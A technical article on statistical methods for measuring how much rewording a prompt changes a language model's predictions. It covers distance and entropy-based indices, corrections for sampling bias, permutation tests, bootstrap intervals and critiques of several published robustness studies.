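Repeated runs on the same text are an exception. We use them to estimate P and Q, so we average them for each wording before calculating any distance. We then average the distances over paraphrases, and finally over inputs.

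The last two steps determine how much each input counts. If one input has a single paraphrase at a distance of 0.30 and another has nine at 0.05 each, averaging within inputs first gives 0.175, while pooling all ten pairs gives 0.075. The first figure describes a typical input. Inputs are also the right units for a confidence interval, rather than pairs, because paraphrases of one input share its margin.

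### Several paraphrases of one input

D compares each paraphrase with the original, but there are other ways to summarise a set of wordings. In an invented example, three reviews each have two possible labels and five paraphrases, and the model gives every original a 0.90 probability of being positive. With two labels, the TV between two wordings is the difference between their probabilities of being positive.

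| | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" for the paraphrases | 0.60 five times | 0.90 four times, 0.30 once | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 |
| Mean distance from the original | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Mean over all pairs of paraphrases | 0 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Mean distance from the average paraphrase | 0 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Maximum distance from the original | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

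The mean distance from the original estimates how far rewording this text moves the prediction. It suits a benchmark, where the original has a published result. In review 1 the distance is large even though the predictions for the paraphrases all agree, which could happen if the model saw the original in training.

The mean over all pairs of wordings estimates how much the model's predictions would differ between two people who said the same thing in their own words. No wording serves as the reference, so the set can include the original.

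The distance from a central distribution measures how widely the predictions scatter around the model's typical answer. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) prefer it to the distance between pairs, arguing that it stops outliers from "quadratically skewing the metric". An outlier can have that effect on a sum over pairs, but not on a mean. Choosing the distance from the centre over the pairwise mean hardly changes an outlier's influence. In review 2, the outlier raises the pairwise mean to 0.24 and the distance from the centre to 0.19. With 20 paraphrases, one of them an outlier, the two figures would be 0.060 and 0.057.

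The maximum shows the worst wording found, and it tends to rise as we try more paraphrases. A high percentile doesn't have this problem. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 0.30, the 90th percentile is 0.27 however many paraphrases we draw, and one in ten moves the prediction further than that. But five paraphrases are too few to estimate the percentile for a single input, because there is a 59% chance that all five distances fall below it. Taking the percentile over all the pairs in the test set is more practical.

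### Splitting the total entropy

Some published indices use entropy instead of distances. Let Qₖ be the model's output distribution on the *k*-th of K wordings, and let M be the average of these distributions. The entropy H(M) is the total uncertainty about the label when we pick a wording at random. It is high when the model is unsure on each wording, but also when it is confident on each wording and its answers differ.

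The generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence separates these causes. It extends JSD from two distributions to any number, as the average KL of each from their mean:

JSD(Q₁, …, Q_K) = (1/K) Σₖ KL(Qₖ‖M)

Writing out KL and splitting the logarithm of the ratio gives

JSD = (1/K) Σₖ Σⱼ qₖⱼ log₂ qₖⱼ − (1/K) Σₖ Σⱼ qₖⱼ log₂ mⱼ

The first term is minus the average entropy of the wordings. In the second, averaging qₖⱼ over the wordings gives mⱼ, so the term, with its minus sign, is the entropy of M. Rearranging,

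H(M) = (1/K) Σₖ H(Qₖ) + JSD(Q₁, …, Q_K)

Total entropy is therefore the average entropy per wording plus the generalised JSD. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) gives this identity for any set of weights, so common wordings can count for more than rare ones. The generalised JSD reduces to the ordinary JSD when there are two equally weighted distributions. With more wordings, its maximum can exceed 1 bit, and for three labels it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

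| Five paraphrases | Total entropy | Average entropy | Generalised JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three (1, 0), two (0, 1) | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Three (0.9, 0.1), two (0.3, 0.7) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The first two rows have nearly the same total entropy, but in the first the model is completely uncertain whatever the wording, while in the second it is certain every time and its answer depends on the wording.

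*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) calls the two parts sampling uncertainty and paraphrase uncertainty, and measures sensitivity as paraphrase uncertainty's share of the total. That share is about 31% in the last row. A share can mislead when the total is small. If the model is certain of one answer for 19 of 20 wordings and certain of another for the last, the share is 100%, the same as for an even split, although the generalised JSD is 0.29 bits for the 19-to-1 split and 1 bit for the even one. The paper replaces entropy with the variance of text embeddings, because entropy requires sorting outputs into distinct classes. A classifier's labels are already distinct classes, so entropy works for them.

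Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, report both parts. They gave 28 models moral scenarios with two possible actions, asking about each scenario in six forms (three question templates, each with both orders of the actions). Their consistency score is 1 minus the generalised JSD, and they report the average entropy alongside it. Some models had high total entropy even in scenarios with an obvious answer. For some of these models the answer changed with the question form, while others split their probability between the two actions in every form.

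The split also extends to a whole test set. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) shows that when distributions are grouped, their total divergence is the divergence between the groups plus the average divergence within them. If each input and its paraphrases form a group, the entropy of the average prediction over the test set is the sum of three parts: differences between inputs, differences between wordings of one input, and uncertainty within a wording.

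Suppose a model predicts (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) for two wordings of one input, and (0.1, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.7) for two wordings of another. The overall average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit. Of this, 0.28 bits come from the difference between inputs, 0.05 from wording and 0.68 from uncertainty within a wording (the parts are rounded). A model that answered (0.5, 0.5) to everything would have no sensitivity to wording, but the part from the difference between inputs would also be zero, showing that the model is useless for telling them apart.

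Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, divide the variance of responses into the same three parts. They paraphrase prompts by translating them through several languages and back into English. Across five Llama and Gemma models, what the user wanted usually explained a larger share of the variance in the larger models. The gains were often modest, and the larger models could also be more sensitive to phrasing.

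### Indices built on an averaged distribution

An index of paraphrase sensitivity should be zero when the model predicts (0.5, 0.5) for every wording, and high when it is certain each time but gives one answer for three wordings and the other answer for two. The table applies this test to four published indices. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) introduced the index of that name, and Zhuo and colleagues introduced PromptSensiScore.

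| Index, with two labels | Five at (0.5, 0.5) | Certain answers, three to two |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised JSD, for comparison | 0 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity (Errica and colleagues) | 1 | 0.97 |
| Multi-distribution divergence (Moore and colleagues) | 0 | 0.44 |
| POSIX | 0 | infinite |
| PromptSensiScore, sampled answers | 0.5 on average | 0.6 |

Errica and colleagues define sensitivity as the total entropy divided by its maximum, where C is the number of classes:

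S = H(M) / log C

By the split, this is the sum of the average entropy and the generalised JSD, divided by log C, so it mixes uncertainty with sensitivity. Their experiments largely avoid this mixing because they used a temperature of zero, so each of the 30 wordings produced one label and the average entropy was zero. The published values are therefore generalised JSDs of the chosen labels, divided by log C.

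This solution can exaggerate small changes in the predicted probabilities. If half the wordings give (0.51, 0.49) and half give (0.49, 0.51), the chosen labels split evenly and sensitivity is 1, but the generalised JSD of the probabilities is only 0.0003 bits.

The score also depends on the number of classes, C. Errica and colleagues added an "N/A" class for unusable outputs, and C appears to include it. On TREC, which has six question types, they report a sensitivity of 0.17 for a question that the model classified correctly with 27 of 30 wordings. If the other three answers agreed with each other, dividing the entropy by log 7 gives 0.17, while dividing by log 6 gives 0.18. Other values they report for TREC are also consistent with log 7.

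Their second index, consistency, compares two different inputs, x and x′, that have the same correct class:

Consistency(x, x′) = 1 − TV(Mₓ, Mₓ′)

Each M is an average over wordings, so differences between wordings can cancel before the distance is calculated. If, for both inputs, half the wordings give one label and half give another, consistency is 1 even if the model changes its answer with every rewording. Errica and colleagues note that a random predictor would score about 1 on both indices. Consistency therefore measures whether a model treats members of a class alike. It is useful for finding groups of similar errors, but it does not measure paraphrase sensitivity.

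These are their results for two older models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, with the simplest prompt. CommitmentBank and RTE are both entailment tasks, and Web of Science sorts abstracts by field:

| | Llama 3 sensitivity | Llama 3 consistency | Mixtral sensitivity | Mixtral consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank | 0.018 | 0.956 | 0.203 | 0.625 |
| RTE | 0.157 | 0.701 | 0.195 | 0.669 |
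| Web of Science | 0.043 | 0.479 | 0.112 | 0.483 |

The smallest change the sensitivity score can register is one differing answer among 30. The size of that change implies that Llama 3 gave more than one label to at most about one in six CommitmentBank examples. Llama 3 has low sensitivity and low consistency on Web of Science. It gives different labels to texts from the same field, but rewording the instructions seldom changes those labels.

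Llama 3's sensitivity is almost nine times higher on RTE than on CommitmentBank. This is weak evidence that RTE is harder to answer consistently, because some of the RTE rewordings changed the task. Errica and colleagues reworded the instructions but not the premises or hypotheses. RTE has two labels, entailment and everything else, but eight of the nine rewordings they print list three relations, such as "entailment, contradiction, or neutrality". The same phrasing is correct for CommitmentBank, which has three labels.

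Other results fit this explanation. When the prompt included one worked example per class, which would show the model the two labels, Llama 3's sensitivity on RTE fell to 0.048 and its F1 score, a measure of correctness, rose from 0.57 to 0.82. With the simple prompt, Mixtral was about equally sensitive on both tasks.

Moore and colleagues compare each answer with a central distribution, C*, chosen to minimise the average JSD:

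Divergence = (1/K) Σₖ JSD(C*, Qₖ)

*On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2019) studies this centre, called the Jensen-Shannon centroid, which is not generally the same as the average distribution. If the model is certain of one answer on three paraphrases and certain of the other answer on two, the average is (0.60, 0.40) and the centroid is about (0.66, 0.34). The index passes the test because it is always zero for identical distributions. But the index and the average entropy don't sum to the total uncertainty, so the index can't be used to calculate what share of the uncertainty comes from wording.

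The published values are on the scale of the square root of JSD in nats, with maxima of 0.46 for two labels and 0.56 for three. The printed formula, in bits, would give maxima of 0.31 and 0.46, so a reader who follows it could mistake the published two-label maximum for the three-label one.

They chose a divergence over the entropy of the top answers across wordings for two reasons. That entropy treats a narrow preference the same as a certain one, and it falls slowly, remaining at about 0.5 bits when only one answer in nine disagrees. The first reason is sound and applies to the results of Errica and colleagues. The second is a matter of scale, because the generalised JSD is also about 0.5 bits in that case.

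On questions about values, such as whether euthanasia is acceptable, Moore and colleagues found that large models from 2024 were at least as consistent across paraphrases as 81 human participants. Across different questions on the same topic, Llama 3 had an average inconsistency score of 0.19, and the human participants 0.29. A score of 0.19 is what we would get if half the answers were (0.76, 0.24) and half were (0.24, 0.76), each a TV of about 0.26 from their mean. The topic scores don't measure paraphrase sensitivity, since a person can consistently call euthanasia moral and oppose legalising it.

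### Indices built on pairs of wordings

POSIX measures how much the probability of a response changes when another wording replaces the one that produced it. Write xⱼ for a wording, yⱼ for the model's response to it and Lⱼ for the number of tokens in that response. For N wordings of one prompt,

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) |log (P(yⱼ|xᵢ) / P(yⱼ|xⱼ))|

The POSIX index for a dataset is the average of ψ over its prompts. It is closely related to KL, because if the model samples its responses, the average log-ratio without the absolute value or the division by length estimates the KL between the distributions for two wordings. POSIX is correctly zero when all five distributions are identical, however uncertain they are. But like KL, it has no upper limit and depends heavily on small probabilities. If the answers in the three-to-two example have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and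 0, ψ is 2.8 nats. With 0.9999 and 0.0001, it is 5.5 nats, although the predictions have hardly changed.

POSIX can also miss a shift in probability between labels that the model did not choose. For example, if a paraphrase changes the label probabilities from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) and the model answers with its top label both times, ψ is 0 but TV is 0.20.

Chatterjee and colleagues designed the index for responses of any length, for which a full distribution is impractical to compute. They wanted it to rise with the number of different responses, how evenly those responses were spread, how much they differed in meaning, and how much the probability of one repeated response varied. On eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it correlated with all four in the expected direction. The index requires scoring every response under every other wording, which makes 420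 ordered pairs for a prompt and its 20 variants. A classifier needs only 21 runs, because each run gives the probability of every label.

On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, paraphrasing the question gave a POSIX of 0.11 to 0.19 for seven of the eight models and 0.83 for OLMo-7B-Instruct. Changing the prompt template gave 0.81 to 1.67. Some of that gap may come from the format of the output rather than the choice of answer. The models generated five tokens, but an option's letter normally takes only one. A template that altered the other tokens would therefore raise POSIX even if the chosen letter stayed the same, and a shift in the letter alone would shrink to a fifth of its size. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the paraphrase POSIX from 0.16 to 0.035 for Llama-2-7b and from 0.11 to 0.05 for Mistral-7B, and further examples made little difference.

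PromptSensiScore uses correctness instead of probabilities. If Yᵢ is 1 when the answer to wording *i* is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the score for one input is the average of |Yᵢ − Yⱼ| over all pairs of wordings, and the score for the dataset is the average over inputs. With 12 wordings, one wrong answer makes 11 of the 66 pairs disagree, for a score of 0.17, and three wrong answers make 27 pairs disagree, for a score of 0.41. One minus the score is the share of pairs in which both answers are correct or both are wrong, so it estimates the paraphrastic consistency that Srikanth and colleagues define.

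The score cannot separate uncertainty from sensitivity to wording. If a model gives two answers equal probability under every wording and its answers are sampled, half the pairs will disagree by chance. That is nearly as many as when the model is certain of its answer to each wording but the answers split three to two. Zhuo and colleagues used greedy decoding, which removes the random variation but lets a tiny shift in probability near a tie count as a full disagreement. They also found that models gave their top answer a higher probability on the questions with the lowest scores, which is consistent with larger margins making flips less likely.

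Two different wrong answers count as agreement, so a model that always fails gets a perfect score of 0. This can make a less accurate model look more stable. On the programming test HumanEval, with 12 prompt templates, Llama 3 70B had a score of 0.07 and an average accuracy of 71%, while GPT-4o had a score of 0.15 and an average accuracy of 80%. Zhuo and colleagues found that Llama 3 tended to fail the hard problems under every template, while GPT-4o solved some of them under certain templates, which partly explains Llama 3's lower score.

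## Telling a real shift from sampling noise

The distances described so far require knowing P and Q exactly. An evaluator who counts labels in repeated answers can only estimate them, and two estimates will usually differ even if the wording has no effect. These chance differences make the average distance too high.

### Why estimated distances come out too high

Suppose a model calls a review positive half the time, and a paraphrase leaves this unchanged. The true TV is 0. If ten answers to the original include six "positive" labels and ten answers to the paraphrase include four, the measured TV is 0.20. With two equally likely labels and n answers per wording, the expected TV is

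E[TV] = C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ ≈ 0.56 / √n

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For n = 10 this is 184,756 / 1,048,576, or 0.176. Testing more inputs only gives a more precise estimate of this wrong value. The table shows the expected TV in other cases where nothing has moved:

| Answers per wording | Two labels, 50:50 | Two labels, 90:10 | Three equal labels | Six equal labels |
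|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.176 | 0.100 | 0.248 | 0.385 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 0.073 | 0.177 | 0.277 |
| 50 | 0.080 | 0.047 | 0.112 | 0.177 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.034 | 0.080 | 0.126 |

Halving the error takes about four times as many answers. The error also grows with the number of labels, so 10 answers with two labels, 20 with three and 50 with six are about equally noisy. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) gives the general rule for equally likely outcomes: the number of samples needed to estimate a distribution to within a fixed TV distance is proportional to the number of outcomes. The 90:10 column matters when comparing two models because, even if wording affects neither model, the less certain one will look more sensitive to it.

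JSD has the same problem. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) restates the classical result that entropy calculated from n samples is too low by about (r − 1)/2n nats on average, where r is the number of labels. JSD is the entropy of the midpoint minus the average entropy of P and Q. The midpoint pools 2n answers, so its entropy is too low by half as much. If P and Q are equal, the calculated JSD is therefore too high by about (r − 1)/4n nats, or 0.36(r − 1)/n bits. With three labels and ten answers per wording, that is 0.072 bits, more than twice the true JSD of 0.033 in pair A, where the label flipped.

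JSD is also the mutual information between the wording and the label, or how much one reveals about the other. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) finds the same upward bias for a conditional form of mutual information, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) corrects for it by subtracting the leading term of the bias. Corrected values for single inputs can be negative. An evaluator should keep them, because replacing them with zero would bring back part of the bias. KL can't be corrected this way, because there is always some chance that a label will be missing from one set, which makes the expected value of its estimate infinite for any number of samples.

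The error is much smaller when the prediction has really moved. If a paraphrase raises the probability of "positive" from 0.5 to 0.8, the true TV is 0.30, and ten answers per wording give about 0.31 on average. Subtracting the expected noise of 0.176 would leave only 0.14. An average distance with the expected noise subtracted is therefore safe only as a lower estimate.

The squared distance allows an exact correction. With two labels, write p̂ and q̂ for the observed shares of "positive". The quantity

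S = (p̂ − q̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) − q̂(1 − q̂)/(n − 1)

equals the true TV² on average, whatever the true probabilities. For eight "positive" answers out of ten against three out of ten, S is 0.25 − 0.018 − 0.023 = 0.209. Averaging S over inputs and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square TV, which counts large shifts more heavily than the ordinary average.

### Variation from the server

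Reading the label probabilities directly avoids sampling error, but repeated runs can still differ slightly, even with the temperature set to zero. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c may not exactly equal a + (b + c). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the same additions in the same order give the same result, so rounding alone does not make a model unpredictable. But a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can change the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies varying server load, and therefore varying batch size, as the main cause of the differences.

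A small change in a model's scores moves a label's probability most when that probability is near 0.5. With two labels, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 but only 0.01δ at p = 0.99. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) observed this pattern across several models and processors, with negligible variation for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8.

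Price and colleagues measured how much a token's probability varied between repeated readings of Qwen3-0.6B on the inference engine vLLM. When they scored responses in batches of 256, the relative standard deviation was 0.019. For a label with a probability of 0.5, that is about 0.01, far less than the error from estimating the probability from ten sampled answers. A second engine, SGLang, returned identical values every time under the same conditions, so the noise has to be measured on the system in use.

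Small numerical differences matter more when a model writes a long answer. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by ten percentage points or more between runs at temperature zero. A model that reasons before choosing a label can therefore give different labels for the same input, even at temperature zero.

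### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the distance between repeated runs on the same input. To measure it, the evaluator runs the model 2n times on each original input, splits the answers at random into two sets of n, and calculates the distance between the sets. The average over inputs is the value that D would take if paraphrasing had no effect. n must be the same as in the comparison with the paraphrases, because the floor depends on n.

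The repeats should run under the same conditions as the paraphrases. Sending all requests in random order prevents a change in server load from affecting only one wording. A cache that returns a stored answer would make the noise floor look like zero, so Price and colleagues turned off one kind of caching. They also found that consecutive readings were slightly correlated.

Flip rates have a noise floor too. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to three possible answers, and the evaluator samples one answer per wording at a temperature of 1, even two answers to the same wording will disagree 54% of the time.

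*PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026) measured a noise floor before testing how grammar and typing errors affect three older models. Each model answered each of 200 requests for ten film recommendations ten times at temperature zero. The average Jaccard overlap between two lists from the same request was 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.95 for Llama 3.2 and 0.93 for DeepSeek-7B. An overlap of 0.90 means the lists differed by about one film every two runs.

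The thesis also reports how much the average IMDb rating of the recommended films varied between runs. For Llama 3.2, the standard deviation for a single request was 0.024. The average rating rose by 0.628 when the request contained misplaced spaces, which is 26 times the standard deviation and too large to be plausibly explained by run-to-run noise.

An average shift should be compared with the noise in an average over the same number of inputs. Over 200 requests, that noise is much smaller than the noise in a single request, so smaller effects can be detected. For example, dropping prepositions made GPT-4o-mini recommend slightly more popular films. The effect was 0.048 on a logarithmic scale, below the single-request standard deviation of 0.060, but it was statistically significant (p = 0.009) because many requests shifted in the same direction.

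### A permutation test on the labels

The noise floor describes a whole test set. To judge whether one paraphrase had an effect, we can use a permutation test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance as large as the one observed. If the wording makes no difference, each answer could equally well have come from either version. The test therefore pools the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the distance each time.

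Suppose ten answers to each wording of an NLI problem give these counts:

| | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2 |
| Paraphrase | 3 | 7 |

The TV is 0.50, and most people would read the table as a clear change of mind. Together, the 20 answers contain 11 "entailment" and nine "neutral" labels, and there are 184,756 ways to divide them into two sets of ten. The TV is at least 0.50 if the first set contains eight or more "entailment" labels, or three or fewer. We can count the ways of reaching each result:

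- Eight "entailment" and two "neutral": C(11, 8) × C(9, 2) = 165 × 36 = 5,940 ways.
- Nine and one: 55 × 9 = 495 ways.
- Ten and none: 11 × 1 = 11 ways.

These add up to 6,446. Results at the other extreme are equally common, so the total is 12,892, or 7.0% of all divisions. The p-value is 0.070, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. If 20 answers per wording had shown the same proportions (16 to 4 and 6 to 14), the p-value would have been 0.004. A p-value above the threshold therefore doesn't show that the prediction didn't change. Even with 20 answers per wording, counts of 14 to 6 and 8 to 12, a TV of 0.30, give a p-value of 0.11.

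With more labels or more answers, listing every division is impractical, so a program shuffles the answers B times. If c of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

The added ones count the observed arrangement as one of the possible shuffles, which prevents a p-value of exactly zero. The test works with any distance. The average distance over the shuffles, 0.19 in the example above, also estimates the noise floor for that pair without extra runs of the model. However, shuffling assumes that the answers are independent, so repeated runs of the originals are still useful for detecting drift or caching.

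### Testing many paraphrases at once

A study with 500 inputs and five paraphrases each would run 2,500 of these tests. If no paraphrase had any effect, up to 125 p-values would, on average, fall below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00002 here and keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

With two labels and ten answers per wording, the smallest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or 0.000011, which occurs when all ten answers change from one label to the other. If even one answer stays the same, the pair fails the corrected test. A test based on random shuffles would need at least 49,999 of them per pair to reach the threshold.

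The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the pairs it selects, rather than the chance of any false positive. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one at or below 0.05 × its rank / 2,500, and counts that pair and all those before it as changed. This suits an evaluator who wants a list of suspicious paraphrases to read.

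An evaluator who only wants to know whether paraphrasing has any effect needs a single test. For each shuffle, the evaluator randomly reassigns the answers among all the wordings of each input, never between inputs, and recalculates D for the whole test set. The p-value is again the share of shuffles with a D at least as large as the observed one, and because there is only one test, it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The test combines weak evidence from many inputs, so it can detect an average shift even when no single pair is significant. With enough data it will also detect shifts too small to matter, so the evaluator needs a separate limit to judge whether a shift is large enough to matter.

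### Confidence intervals from whole inputs

A confidence interval for D has to allow for the choice of inputs. The bootstrap does this by resampling them. If there are 500 inputs, a program draws 500 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each input keeps all its paraphrases and their distances. The program calculates D, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

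Drawing the 2,500 pairs separately would make the interval too narrow, because distances for the same input tend to be similar, especially when they share the same sampled answers to the original. Suppose the distances have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.6 within each input. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.15/√2,500 = 0.003. With five pairs per input, the correct standard error is √(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 1.84 times as large, or about 0.0055.

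To compare two models, the program should draw the same inputs for both and calculate the difference in D each time. Inputs that are difficult for both models then affect both averages, so much of their influence cancels in the difference.

The bootstrap doesn't remove the upward bias. With ten answers per wording and no real shift, the bootstrap would produce a narrow interval around 0.176. Resampling the individual answers as well would increase the bias, because it adds a second round of sampling error to every distance. It is safer to calculate either S or the difference between the distance and the noise floor for each pair, and then resample whole inputs.

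### Dividing a fixed budget

More inputs reduce the random error in D, while more answers per wording reduce the bias. With a budget of 60,000 runs, an evaluator could choose any of these designs:

| Inputs | Paraphrases per input | Answers per wording | Expected TV if nothing moved (50:50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.176 |
| 500 | 5 | 20 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 30 | 0.103 |
| 300 | 1 | 100 | 0.056 |
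| 100 | 5 | 100 | 0.056 |

If the true distances have a standard deviation of 0.10 between inputs and 0.10 between paraphrases of one input, the standard error of D is between about 0.004 and 0.012 in all five designs, much smaller than the bias. The fourth design is the best of the five for reporting the plain average TV. Using S removes the bias, so it is then better to have more inputs with fewer answers each.

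If every wording takes the same compute to run, the number of paraphrases per input that minimizes random error is about σ_w/σ_b, where σ_w is the standard deviation between paraphrases of one input and σ_b is the standard deviation between inputs. In the example the ratio is 1, so one paraphrase each for many inputs is better than five each for a few. Five may still be worthwhile if suitable inputs are scarce or if the evaluator wants a result for each input.

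Every paraphrase is compared with the original, so the original should have more sampled answers than each paraphrase. For K paraphrases, the best ratio is √K to 1, so when K is 4 the original should have twice as many answers as each paraphrase. The noise floor must then be estimated from sets of answers with the same unequal sizes.

A small pilot provides the standard deviations. Price and colleagues used their first 64 responses to choose how often to repeat each measurement, and counted the pilot toward the budget. Lacalamita instead assumed a standard deviation of 0.5 for film ratings and concluded that 200 requests would detect a shift of 0.1 with 80% probability, but the formula printed in *PARSE* gives 392. The figure of 200 is right only if the formula's factor of 2 is dropped, which is appropriate if 0.5 is the standard deviation of the differences between paired results.

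If the model instead returns exact label probabilities, one run per wording is usually enough, and almost the whole budget can go toward testing more inputs.

### Comparing free-text answers

Some systems answer in free text that doesn't fit a fixed set of labels. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, adapt the permutation test to this case. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, has four steps:

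1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed one.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding and calculate cosine similarities. One set of scores, P₀, compares every two answers to the original. The other, P₁, compares every answer to the original with every answer to the changed prompt. With k = 20, P₀ has 190 scores and P₁ has 400.
3. Calculate the JSD between the two sets of scores. This is the effect size, ω.
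4. Shuffle the 2k answers between the prompts, recalculate both sets of scores and ω, and obtain a p-value from the formula (1 + c)/(1 + B).

The last step must shuffle the answers, not the scores. An earlier version of the method, in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), shuffled the scores. Each answer contributes to dozens of scores, so the scores are correlated, and shuffling them treats 590 scores from only 40 answers as independent evidence.

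The JSD in this method compares distributions of similarity scores, not the answer distributions P and Q, so it can be zero even when P and Q differ substantially. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" equally often to the original and always answers "yes" to the paraphrase, a TV of 0.50. Two answers to the original agree half the time, and so do an answer to the original and one to the paraphrase. P₀ and P₁ are therefore identical, and ω is zero apart from sampling error.

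JSD can also reach its maximum when the answers change only slightly. If all answers to the original are identical, every score in P₀ is 1. If the answers to the paraphrase are also identical to each other but differ slightly from the original's, every score in P₁ might be 0.99. The two sets of scores do not overlap, so JSD is 1 bit, just as it would be if every score in P₁ were 0.10. Cosine similarities are continuous, so in practice the result also depends on how the program groups them into bins.

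Including the similarities among the answers to the paraphrase solves the first problem. The calculation averages the similarity within each set of answers, takes the mean of those two averages, and subtracts the average similarity between the sets. For the "yes" and "no" example, with a similarity of 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, this gives (0.5 + 1)/2 − 0.5 = 0.25, which is the square of the TV. With two labels, the calculation is identical to S.

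### The persona experiment

Rauba and colleagues tested the method by adding "Act as a doctor", or another role, to a healthcare question. They expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and other roles to change them. The table shows ω for three of their nine models, with † marking p-values below 0.05:

| Role | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.41† |
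| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24† |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30† |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Comedian | 0.32† | 0.36† | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.31† | 0.18 |
| Reviewer for an AI conference | 0.28† | 0.30† | 0.19 |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

For GPT-4, "comedian" had a significant effect and "doctor" did not, but ω for "doctor" was still 0.22. The method produces values around 0.2 when it detects no effect, so ω needs a noise floor, just as TV does. An ω of 0.24 was significant for Gemma but 0.27 was not for GPT-4, so ω also has no fixed threshold for significance.

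They concluded that small models respond less predictably to roles than large ones. Gemma fits this description, but Llama-3.1-8B reacted to three of the four non-medical roles and none of the medical ones, which matched their expectations better than GPT-4's results did. The p-values are also not corrected for multiple comparisons. With 72 combinations of role and model, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0007, and only two of the 18 significant results had p-values below 0.001.

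These roles are not paraphrases, because someone who asks a model to act as a comedian wants a different answer. The experiment therefore shows whether the method can detect a change, not whether models are sensitive to wording. Including a few changes that should affect the answer is still useful, because if the test misses those as well, a non-significant result for a paraphrase means little. For example, another of their experiments changed either a patient's name, which should not affect the advice, or medical details such as cholesterol, which should.

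The results also depend on two choices in the method. The first is the distance in step 3. The team repeated the test with six distances and reported that the conclusions were consistent, but their figures show large differences:

| Distance | Significant medical roles (of 4) | Significant other roles (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0 | 2 |
| Euclidean | 0 | 3 |
| Wasserstein | 0 | 3 |
| Energy distance (three versions) | 4 | 4 |

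The roles ranked in a broadly similar order, with "child" and "comedian" near the top. But an evaluator using an energy distance would conclude that "Act as a doctor" changes the answers, while one using JSD would not.

The second choice is the embedding model. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, and their ω values were 0.17 to 0.21. With each of three other embedding models, all eight roles had significant effects, although ω for the medical roles was only 0.02 to 0.09. Small changes are easier to detect with an embedding that gives very similar scores to all answers to the same prompt. A free-text result therefore applies only to the combination of model, embedding and distance used to get it. If the answers can be sorted into labels, a test on the labels avoids these choices.

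### Estimating TV between long responses

TV can also apply to free text if we treat every possible response as a separate label. There are too many responses to list, so Price and colleagues estimate the distance by sampling. They choose one of the two distributions by a coin toss, draw a response from it, and calculate its probabilities, *a* and *b*, under the two distributions. The average of |a − b|/(a + b) over many draws estimates the TV. In pair A, this fraction is 0.20 for entailment, 0.25 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. Those labels are drawn with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the expected average is 0.20, which equals the TV.

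The method needs token probabilities. In a simulation, estimating TV from sampled tokens alone took about 600 times as many queries to reach the same accuracy. The difference was greater on real engines, because many responses contain at least one rare token that sampling is unlikely to reproduce.

Noise in the token probabilities makes the TV estimate too high. Price and colleagues reduce the noise by scoring each response repeatedly and averaging. Repeated scoring also separates noise from a real difference. When they compared two settings that turned out to run the same underlying code, the estimated TV kept falling towards the noise floor as they added repeats. For two settings that ran different code, it levelled off at a positive value.

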